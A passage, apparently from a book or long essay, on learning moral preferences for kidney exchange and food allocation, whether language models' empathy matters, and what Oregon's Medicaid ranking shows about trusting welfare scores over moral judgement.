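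The wording of the task mattered too. In a second study, asking players to rate their feelings before they decided made both people and models punish more, and for three of the four models the increase was larger than for people. (Whether such ratings reflect anything felt is a question about empathy.)

### Learning who should get a kidney

Designers can also learn a fairness rule for one resource by asking the public who should receive it. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors don't match them. If Gita's brother can give a kidney to Hal, and Hal's wife can give one to Gita, both patients get a transplant. A computer looks for the set of swaps that treats the most patients, and several sets often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgement to break the ties.

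They first asked 100 people which attributes of patients a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. They kept the three attributes with the most support: age, health that depends on behaviour, and general health. (They had given age as an example in the question, which probably made it more popular.) They gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight imaginary patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people saw every pair and chose which of the two patients should get the only kidney.

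The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model, the kind used in RLHF, to all the answers. In their version, each patient has a positive score, and the chance that someone chooses a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of the pair's scores. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scores 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scores 0.236. The model predicts that 1 ÷ 1.236, or 81 per cent, of people would choose the healthy one. An otherwise healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker scores 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scores 0.070.

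As in RLHF, the scores don't show how strongly people feel, and nobody had said whether two patients of one kind should outweigh three of another, so Freedman's team never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can treat. Among the sets of transplants that treat that many, it then picks the one with the highest total score.

In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm and the adapted one both found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or their donor had type AB, and for them a rule that only breaks ties can largely decide whether they get a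 kidney.

Freedman and colleagues replaced the original scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for the most preferred patient down to 0.993 for the least, and the results hardly changed. The two sets of scores can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution treats the most and least preferred patients, and another treats the second and third. The original scores favour the first solution, by 1.003 to 0.339, while the evenly spaced ones favour the second, by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were apparently too rare to affect the totals.

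The study was a proof of concept, and the researchers advise against using its scores in a real exchange. People also judged only one pair of patients at a time. Someone who would give a kidney to the younger patient in every pair might still object to a policy under which old patients with rare matches almost never get one, and none of the 28 questions would reveal that objection.

### Learning where to send donated food

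In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of organisations that might receive a donation. These participants all knew the work, whereas Freedman's were members of the public recruited online. They compared the organisations on seven features: size, local access to food, income and poverty in the area, time since the last donation, total donations received, and distance from the donor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from the project, with 45 comparisons from each of 19 people.

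Lee's team built a separate model for each participant instead of pooling everyone's answers. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations. Lee and colleagues report that the algorithm favoured organisations in poorer areas more than the charity's past decisions had, without making volunteers drive further. Building the models also helped reveal inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had allocated food.

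Separate models show the charity where groups disagree, whereas a pooled model shows only a compromise between them. If volunteers care most about distance and recipients about poverty, for example, the charity can see this and decide how much say each group should have. That decision is itself about fairness, and the comparisons between organisations don't settle it.

### Comparing the rules themselves

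A designer who has a model of each person's preferences can combine them in many ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method for calculating how each way would affect each person. They assume that a person's preference between two options is a weighted sum of the differences between the options' features. To calculate a system's effect on her, they take the share of the time the system picks the option she prefers in each case, subtract one half, multiply by the strength of her preference, and average the results over all cases.

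Suppose Priya and Quinn disagree about which patient should get a kidney. Priya gives 2 points for each extra decade of life and 0.2 for each year a patient has waited, while Quinn gives 1 and 0.6. In one case, patient A would gain one decade more than patient B but has waited five years less. Priya's preference for A over B is 2 − 1 = 1, and Quinn's is 1 − 3 = −2. In another case, A would gain two decades more than B and has again waited five years less.

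| | Priya's preference for A | Quinn's preference for A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra decade, five years less waiting | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Two extra decades, five years less waiting | 3 | −1 | 2 |

If a random person decides each case, the system picks A half the time and both people score 0 on average. A system that picks the option with the higher total score chooses B in the first case and A in the second. Priya then scores (−0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and Quinn scores (1 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Both are better off because each gives way in the case they care less about. Under the researchers' assumptions, RLHF on pooled answers has the same average effect as letting a random rater decide each case, so it would not produce these gains.

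They applied the method to the food data, to answers from a kidney study with five features, to choices from the Moral Machine, and to ratings of chatbot answers. Letting a random person decide gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but the total falls short of the best achievable, by 15.7 per cent for kidneys, 31.0 per cent for food and 41.8 per cent for the Moral Machine. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features counted in a patient's or organisation's favour and differed over how much. Visitors to the Moral Machine often also disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against someone.

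The designer can also set a minimum score for every person, and raising that minimum as far as possible gives a version of maximin. In the chatbot data, minimum scores protected the people whom the other rules left worse off than random answers would, but they reduced the average score.

The scores measure how well a system's choices fit the respondents' preferences, and most respondents aren't the patients or the hungry. A rule could please every respondent and still be bad for patients. The totals also depend on comparing preferences between people, which the data can't justify. In a Bradley–Terry model, someone who answers consistently gets large weights, and someone who wavers gets small ones. If Quinn held the same views but wavered more, his preferences might come out as −0.8 and −0.4 instead of −2 and −1. The total would then favour patient A in both cases, and Quinn would lose both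 because he answered less consistently.

### When people change their answers

Most people waver when asked the same moral question repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about who should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They hid these questions among dozens of others and changed the order of the patients and their features. In one question, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependant and has waited seven. The patients also differ in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. About 63 per cent of all answers favoured A.

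In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial questions like this one, and less than 1 per cent of the time on three easy ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six questions. These rates understate the problem for a designer who asks only once. If someone gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

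Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied, because they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were less stable when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as one would expect if people change their minds mostly about close calls. A system that copied either answer in such a case would stay close to the person's views, although the choice would matter a great deal to the patients.

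Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight features. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong more often for people with unstable answers and shifting weights than for the most stable group. For one kind of model, the difference was 16 percentage points. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training.

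Part of this apparent change comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers per session. Boerstler's team checked this by simulating people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for real people. So most of the disagreement between a real person's models could arise even if she never changed her mind.

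When people do change their answers, the designer has to decide which answer to copy. Many of the more stable participants in the 2025 study relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, which would make their later answers better evidence of their views, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make the earlier answers better evidence. Keswani and his co-authors conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that designers also need people's reasons.

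A program that learns people's moral preferences can use active learning, which means choosing each new question to learn as much as possible from the answer. These questions are often close calls. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's value depends on the model's assumptions and on how much people's answers vary.

### What interviews reveal

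For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a straight line can't represent. Some, for example, thought waiting time became important only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis typically live for five to ten. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Several ignored small differences, even in features they considered important.

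Suppose a woman gives patients 4 points if they have waited at least five years and none otherwise. Patients who have waited 1, 3, 5 and 7 years then get 0, 0, 4 and 4 points. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.8 points a year, so it puts a five-year wait only 1.6 points above a three-year wait. If the patient who has waited three years would gain extra life that she values at 3 points, she would still choose the patient who has waited five years, since 4 is more than 3, but the linear model would predict the opposite.

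A more flexible model can fix some of this. When Wojtowicz's team added a squared term for each feature in their kidney data, accuracy on new answers rose from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent. On questions that people had already seen, it reached 92.5 per cent, close to the limit of 93.1 per cent set by people's own inconsistency. But the same change made predictions worse for the food data, because 45 answers per person were too few to fit the extra terms.

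A model can predict people's choices accurately without representing their reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others counted it because they held the patient responsible for his illness. Two people with these different reasons might choose the same patient in every pair and have identical fitted weights. If they learned that the patient had been sober for ten years, the person worried about the new kidney would probably change her mind, while the one who blamed him might not. Interviewees also interpreted waiting time differently, as a sign of urgency, a measure of suffering, or a place in a queue that others should respect.

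Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they were unsure of their judgements. In a survey that offers only patient A and patient B, someone who is undecided still has to choose, and her answer looks the same as a confident answer. A designer could add an "I can't decide" option and send those cases to a lottery or a doctor. This would suit most of the interviewees, since 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a good deal of human oversight.

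## Reproducing empathy

Some of the people who chose between kidney patients treated a long wait as a sign of how much a patient had suffered. This judgement required them to imagine what years of dialysis are like, which takes empathy. Psychologists use "empathy" to refer to several abilities, and a machine could have one of them without the others.

### Recognising, feeling and caring

Cognitive empathy means working out what another person feels, while affective empathy means feeling something in response. Empathy can also include wanting the other person's life to go better and being willing to make an effort to help. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, call this motivational empathy, and other psychologists call it compassion.

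Suppose a manager is deciding whether to dismiss Omar, who has made a string of mistakes since his wife died. Cognitive empathy gives her information, namely that he is exhausted rather than lazy. Affective empathy directs her attention. She feels some of his grief, so she finds it hard to treat his file like the others on her desk. Concern motivates her to look for a way to keep him on, such as giving him a month's leave.

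People can have any one of these without the others. A fraudster who targets lonely widows is good at cognitive empathy but has no concern for them. A visitor may be so upset by a patient's pain that he leaves the ward. A woman may send money to flood victims every year without feeling sad, because she wants them to recover.

Researchers can test a machine's cognitive empathy by comparing its answers with what people say they feel. A machine has an objective in place of concern, and that objective may or may not give weight to a person's welfare. Conversation alone can't show whether a machine feels anything, because a system trained on human writing could produce the same words either way.

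### What raters prefer

People usually rate language models' replies as more empathic than replies by other people. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a random AI reply would get a higher rating than a random human one about 65 per cent of the time.

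People have also rated AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained helpers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline replied in writing to the same ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. When 247 people rated the replies for compassion from 1 to 5, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47.

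*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, uses longer exchanges. The team had three people and 16 language models write the next reply in each of 300 conversations where someone seeks emotional support. Human raters who didn't know the source of the replies preferred the model's in 46.8 per cent of comparisons and the person's in 35.8 per cent, and called the rest ties. Without the ties, the models won 57 per cent. Hippocratic AI's own model came second in the overall ranking, so the company has an interest in the result.

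The best models lost their advantage in 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry or resisted help. Human responders more often acknowledged the tension or set a limit, while models tended to keep reassuring. The sample is too small to measure the difference well, but a friendly tone is least likely to be enough in conversations like these.

The benchmark's best-known figure measures how well language models judge replies, not how well they write them. In 1,125 comparisons, models picked the same reply as human raters 78.7 per cent of the time, and human raters agreed with one another 79.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that models have the cognitive skill of recognising the kind of reply people find supportive. Where the human raters had no clear consensus, the models' agreement with them fell to 61.3 per cent. When models and people disagreed, the models were more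 likely to favour warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation.

Gueorguieva's team looked for what raters like in AI replies. They sorted the language of empathy into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience of one's own. They recorded the order of the tactics in each reply. A typical AI reply begins by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes adds sympathy or encouragement, and then gives advice and information. A longer version of this template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the AI replies, and 60 to 83 per cent in a sample that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

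In the first of the two studies, the opening part of the template alone matched about 90 per cent of AI replies and 61 per cent of human ones. None of the AI replies in that study described a personal experience, while 17 per cent of the human ones did. In the second study, 68 per cent of replies by Reddit users described one.

Following a template in empathetic replies is not necessarily a fault. Doctors learn a standard order for breaking bad news, and a patient who hears it once has no reason to mind. But someone who brings a chatbot a different problem every evening would get the same sequence every time, and raters who see each reply once can't tell how that repetition would feel.

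### What the ratings leave open

Length may explain part of the preference for AI, but it can't explain all of it. Readers may take a long answer as a sign of effort. In a study of medical questions on Reddit, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to doctors' answers in 78.6 per cent of 585 cases, and ChatGPT's answers were much longer. In Gueorguieva's first study, however, people wrote 234 words on average and one model, Llama 3.1, wrote 147, yet raters gave the model 4.14 for empathy and the people 3.71.

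AI's lead in empathy ratings also depends on whose replies it is compared with. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found that participants rated AI replies 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale than replies by undergraduate research assistants. In another study, they used human replies from crisis volunteers and from people selected for writing well, and the gap was only 0.18. Crisis volunteers train to talk on the telephone, so a written test may understate their ability. The situations also differed between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that much of AI's lead is over average writers. This is not very surprising, since models learn from the writing of millions of people, including many who were good at expressing empathy.

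Most raters also judge a single reply to someone else's problem. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) instead had 109 office workers rate 695 of their own conversations with language models. One poor reply greatly lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation, so a model that does well on single replies may still do badly in a long conversation. When a language model predicted the users' ratings from the transcripts, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the actual ratings. The users' ratings evidently depended partly on expectations and circumstances that an outsider reading the transcript would miss.

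Many tests of empathy were designed for people and don't work on machines. A typical questionnaire asks how far someone agrees with a statement such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully". A person's answer is evidence of empathy because it usually has some connection with what she feels. A language model can give the ideal answer because it has read many such answers, so a high score is weak evidence about its feelings.

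Even in people, the connection between feeling empathy and expressing it is weak. Kumar and colleagues had 968 Americans comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, such as a woman who had lost her job. People who described themselves as more empathic did not express empathy any better. A language model scored the conversations, but in a follow-up experiment human raters broadly agreed with its scores. After personal feedback from an AI coach, 21.6 per cent of participants clearly improved, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who had no feedback. The wording of a reply is therefore poor evidence of whether its writer, human or machine, feels empathy.

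### When people know a reply came from AI

People find replies less empathic when they believe AI wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) independently varied who wrote a message and who recipients were told had written it. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

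Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty for replies believed to come from AI across different models, reply lengths and delays. According to the Hebrew University, they ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. The penalty appeared mainly in replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies presented as human if they suspected that AI had helped.

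The penalty doesn't always cancel AI's lead. In Ovsyannikova's study with crisis volunteers, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when raters didn't know who had written the replies and by 0.38 when they did. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI's relationship advice above human advice whichever label it carried. But 31 per cent failed a check on whether they remembered the task, and many may therefore not have noticed the label.

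Wenger and colleagues let participants choose before each reply whether a person or an AI should provide it. In the first three studies, participants chose a person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, although they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains the apparent conflict by noting that people judge both the words and their source. A widow might treasure a letter of sympathy from her husband's employer, then learn that the company sends it to everyone. The letter is still as well written, but she had also taken it as evidence that someone at the company was thinking of her. She isn't irrational if she now values it less. Whether the same is true of a machine's sympathy depends on what having feelings adds to empathy.

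### Whether moral judgement needs feeling

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we can use reason to work out what an act will do, but that we have to feel disapproval to see it as bad. If he was right, a machine without feelings could predict moral judgements but could not make any of its own.

Psychopathy seems to offer a test of whether moral judgement depends on empathy, because psychopaths are often intelligent but feel little guilt and respond weakly to other people's distress. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other offenders could distinguish acts that are wrong even if a teacher allows them, such as hitting someone, from acts that are fine with permission, such as talking in class. Young children can usually make this distinction, but the psychopaths did not. Blair concluded that people normally learn it by feeling distress when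 others are distressed.

However, the psychopaths had called hitting wrong. They had also called breaches of ordinary rules wrong even with permission, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl repeated the test with 109 offenders. They told the offenders in advance how many of the listed acts most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, so condemning everything no longer helped. Offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they picked out those acts, though some components of the scores did.

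Many researchers now think that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. A follower of Hume can reply that psychopaths only know what other people call wrong, much as a colour-blind driver knows that the top traffic light is the one people call red. This reply is hard to refute, because it allows a psychopath to give the right answer every time without making a moral judgement. But it makes the evidence from psychopathy less useful to Hume's side, since no pattern of answers would count against the view. Psychopaths are also an imperfect test of judgement without feeling, because they have some emotions, including anger, and often have problems with attention and self-control.

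The colour-blind driver relies on the position of the lights, so he may misread them at a junction where they are upside down. A similar practical worry about language models is that they rely on what people with feelings have written, and so may fail in a new kind of case before anyone has reacted to it.

Emotional words can change a model's moral verdicts without any sign that the model feels emotion. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added feelings to descriptions of acts without changing the acts. For example, a model might read that someone bought a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". On a seven-point scale of acceptability, positive emotions raised the ratings of the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15.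 The effects on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were much smaller, and people's ratings did not shift systematically.

Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorb such associations from human writing. That would also explain why models in the fairness game punished more when asked to rate their feelings. If so, the models are responding to emotional language, which is a poor substitute for responding to someone's distress.

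### Whether unfelt empathy has value

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that AI cannot in principle provide the empathy that patients need. On their view, a doctor's emotional response guides her attention to what matters to the patient. She may notice, for example, that a man who asks about side effects is afraid of becoming a burden to his wife. A machine can label the fear, but it has no feelings to guide its attention, so they think it would be wrong to replace human empathy in healthcare with an imitation.

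In 2023 the psychologist Anat Perry, who also worked on Rubin's studies, gave a different argument, based on people's limited time and emotional energy. Someone who spends an evening listening to a friend shows that the friend matters more to them than the other things they could have done. A chatbot can comfort a million people at once and never tires, so its attention doesn't show that any of them matters to it.

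If empathy by definition includes sharing a feeling, a machine that feels nothing can't empathise, though its replies might still help people. Montemayor and his co-authors' claim about attention is partly empirical, and a machine might detect the man's fear by other means, such as patterns learned from thousands of similar conversations. The crisis-line study suggests that models can write replies that seem understanding, but it didn't test whether the models can identify the worry behind a patient's question.

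Perry's argument fits the evidence on labels well, because it predicts that people will mark AI down most when it claims to share their feelings or to care. But Wenger's participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. They may have been judging how much work seemed to have gone into the text, rather than what the writer had given up. People can still give high ratings to replies they know are from AI, so most people don't seem to find them worthless.

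Some psychologists therefore prefer to ask what empathy does for the person who receives it. Inzlicht's *In praise of empathic AI* describes his work with Paul Bloom, Daryl Cameron and Jason D'Cruz on where empathic AI might help and where it might do harm. There is some evidence of immediate benefit. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of verbal harassment, people rated their ability to cope at 5.45 on average after reading AI replies and 3.83 after reading replies by human experts. These ratings were taken straight after reading, so they can't show whether people did cope better, and the evidence on the wellbeing of AI companion users over longer periods is less encouraging.

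How much this benefit is worth depends on the account of welfare. A hedonist counts the comfort in full, even if the person wrongly believes that somebody cares about her. On a desire account, someone who wants to be comforted gets what she wants, but someone who wants another being to care about her does not. As with Nozick's experience machine, the comfort may be real even when its apparent source is missing. Telling users that they are talking to a machine prevents the false belief but reduces the comfort.

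### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom argues that affective empathy, or feeling what others feel, often makes people worse at moral decisions. The arguments above assume that it makes them better. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it directs our concern to whoever is in front of us and away from everyone else. We feel most for people who are near, attractive or like ourselves, and we can't feel a thousand times as much for a thousand people as for one.

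One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her more comfortable. They could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more. About a third of the participants told to stay objective moved her ahead, compared with about three quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

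Empathy can lead someone to help one person instead of many. For example, a doctor might have to choose between giving a drug to one patient in her office and dividing it among eight patients on a list, each of whom would benefit as much. If she feels a tenth as much empathy for each patient on the list as for the one in her office, the eight together count for 0.8 against 1, and she helps the one. If she gave everyone equal weight, the eight would count for 8 against 1.

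Bloom favours what he calls rational compassion, which combines concern for people's good with reasoning about how to promote it. This is encouraging for AI designers because rational compassion requires cognitive empathy and something that plays the role of concern, but not shared feeling.

Bloom's critics reply that people can redirect their empathy. The doctor could read about each of the eight patients, and might never have thought of them as people without some feeling for their situation. Concern can also be as partial as affective empathy, since parents put their own children first whether or not they feel anything at the time. Removing the doctor's feelings would not help if she still cared only about the patient she could see.

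A machine may also learn partiality without having feelings. Most of the models that Sauter and Schirmer tested became more likely to break a rule when doing so would help family or friends. Bloom makes a strong case against using affective empathy to divide resources among many people, but his argument doesn't show that a system without it will be impartial. Designers would have to test for impartiality, for example by swapping which patient the system reads about in detail.

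### Which decisions need someone who cares

Someone could accept all this and still hold that recognising a need and responding to it is enough. For many decisions that seems right. When an ambulance service uses a system to rank emergency calls, a man with chest pain needs it to recognise the danger and send help in time. He would be no worse off if he later learned that it had felt nothing. The same goes for noticing that a pupil is falling behind, or for choosing between programmes A and B. A system needs accurate information about how badly Ann is doing and a rule that gives this its proper weight, and neither requires it to feel sorry for her.

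Other decisions may require concern for the person affected, though perhaps not feeling. Omar's manager looked for a way to keep him on, without being told to, because she wanted things to go well for him. A system could do the same if its objective gave enough weight to his welfare, but it would respond only to needs that its designers had included or that it could learn about. A person who cares about Omar can also notice that the objective has left something out.

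The case for a being that actually feels is strongest when part of what someone needs is to be cared about. A dying woman may want her sister beside her because her sister loves her, and a machine that said the same things would not give her that. Similarly, if a man apologises to the friend he betrayed, a chatbot can tell him that most people would forgive him, but only the friend can forgive him.

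Sentencing someone to prison is harder to classify. Many people would want a judge who understands what losing ten years is like, but they may mainly want someone who is accountable for the decision, and a person could be accountable without feeling much.

A crisis line involves both kinds of task. A model could identify the callers at greatest risk and suggest wording to volunteers, who would still do the talking. But in Wenger's first study, a quarter of participants chose AI in most trials, so some callers might prefer a machine if the service told them plainly what it was and let them choose.

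## Deciding when the welfare score and moral judgement conflict

In 1990 a commission in Oregon ranked medical treatments by how much health each dollar would buy, then refused to use the ranking. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. The commission would list treatments in order of priority, and the legislature would decide how far down the list Medicaid would pay.

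### Oregon's first list

DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, describe the commission's method in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. Hundreds of specialists estimated patients' outcomes with and without each treatment, and 1,001 Oregonians answered a survey about how badly problems such as shortness of breath affect a person's health. The commission then compared each treatment's cost with its benefit. Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process* that cost-effectiveness theory recommends dividing cost by benefit, because funding the treatments with the lowest ratios first buys the most health for a fixed budget.

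Hadorn, a physician who advised the commission, published some of the figures in 1991. Surgery for appendicitis cost $5,744 and improved a patient's health by 0.97, on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), for 48 years. Each year of full health therefore cost 5,744 ÷ (0.97 × 48), or about $123.40. A splint for jaw pain cost $98.51 and improved health by 0.16 for five years, which comes to 98.51 ÷ (0.16 × 5), or about $123.10. Because its cost per year of full health was slightly lower, the splint ranked just above appendicitis surgery, which saves lives.

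According to DiPrete and Coffman, the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. They give the example that it ranked treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, also reports a public outcry.

The commission started again with 17 categories of care. It ranked treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first, maternity care second, and treatments that hardly improve quality of life last. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within categories, and the commissioners then moved items "by hand" where the result still looked wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 items, with bacterial pneumonia at the top.

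In 1992 the federal government rejected this list too. According to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), a set of papers from the US health department, the main reason was that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people. Federal lawyers worried that the survey answers reflected prejudice about life with a disability, so the commission removed them. The government approved another version in 1993, and the plan began in 1994.

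### Bad data, a missing value or a mistaken reaction

One explanation for the strange rankings is that the data were wrong. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list was meant to follow cost-effectiveness, but its rank correlation with those estimates was −0.08, so the two were almost unrelated. The 1991 list, which gave cost a smaller role, had a correlation of 0.39. Published estimates contain errors too, but this is good evidence that Oregon's data were poor. Even small errors could change the rankings. If the splint helped for four years instead of five, a year of health from it would cost about $154, and it would rank well below the surgery.

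But better data would not have removed the problem, because under this formula any treatment can outrank a life-saving operation if it is cheap enough, however little it does for each patient. DiPrete and Coffman conclude that the measure left out how important it is to treat the condition at all. Many people think that saving someone from death matters more than the same total gain in health divided into small improvements for many patients. Bioethicists call a strong version of this view the rule of rescue, the sense that we must save an identifiable person in danger whatever it costs.

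It is also possible that the commissioners' reaction was mistaken. The price of one operation would buy 58 splints, but someone reading down the list naturally compares one operation with one splint. The formula compared one person's life with five years of milder pain for 58 people, which is a harder choice.

The commission could have tested these explanations by correcting the data and then, if the ranking stayed the same, asking people to choose between one operation and 58 splints. If they no longer objected to the ranking, their first reaction was a mistake about the numbers, and if they still objected, the measure had probably omitted something they value. But people might also keep objecting because they share a bias that remains even when they understand the numbers, and some philosophers think many moral intuitions are biases of this kind.

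### Doubts about intuition

In 2005 Peter Singer used Joshua Greene's work on the trolley problem to argue that we should often ignore our intuitions. Singer thinks people recoil from pushing the man because our ancestors could only hurt each other at close range, so we evolved a horror of doing that. We don't recoil in the same way from throwing the switch because our ancestors had no such way to kill. Singer thinks the method of killing makes no moral difference, so a reaction we have only because of this history isn't evidence about right and wrong.

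Greene later compared moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in familiar conditions. They are unreliable for problems that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for, and dividing a state's health budget is surely one of those. On this view, the officials should have trusted the arithmetic once they had checked it.

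The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the science contributes little to the argument, which still needs the premise that pushing and switching are morally alike, and that premise is an intuition. Evolution may also explain why we think pain is bad, a belief that a welfare score depends on. Singer answers that evolution favours concern for oneself and one's family, so it doesn't easily explain the belief that everybody's good matters equally. That is a fair defence of impartiality, but it doesn't show that we should add up welfare, because a rule that always helps the worst-off person is also impartial.

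These doubts matter most when one vivid case drives a decision. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* describes how, in 2005, Britain's health secretary questioned a local decision not to fund the cancer drug Herceptin for one patient. The local officials gave way under pressure, and others elsewhere followed. Nobody knew the names of the patients whom that money would otherwise have helped. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, traces Oregon's plan to a single patient as well, Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who died in 1987 after the state had stopped paying for transplants. But the 1990 list that the commissioners rejected named treatments, not patients, so sympathy for one child is a poor explanation for their decision.

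### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives judgement a larger role. We start with principles and with judgements about cases. When they conflict, we revise whichever we have less reason to believe, and we continue until they fit together. Rawls leaves out judgements that people make in a hurry, when upset, or when they stand to gain.

A welfare score has no special authority in this process. People who favour adding up welfare usually do so partly because it gives the right answer in simple cases, such as saving five people instead of one. Since they rely on judgement in those cases, they need a reason to dismiss it when it conflicts with their view. Oregon's commissioners had spent months on the data and all disagreed with the result, so theirs was a considered judgement in Rawls's sense, or close to it.

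Reflective equilibrium can leave people with beliefs that are consistent but wrong. People who start with a low opinion of life in a wheelchair may end up with a tidy theory that preserves that opinion. The federal government raised roughly this objection to Oregon's survey. The method is therefore more convincing when the people whose lives are being judged take part.

### Whether moral judgement can be codified

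Writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered a different reason for not leaving moral decisions to machines. The philosopher John Danaher sets out their argument in *Should we stop killer robots? (2015)*. They argue that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if that judgement is codifiable, meaning that somebody could reduce it to a complete list of principles. They claim that it isn't codifiable, and conclude that machines can't exercise it.

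The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes seem wrong. "Keep your promises" needs an exception for emergencies, and then someone has to say what counts as an emergency. Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that moral judgement doesn't use general principles at all.

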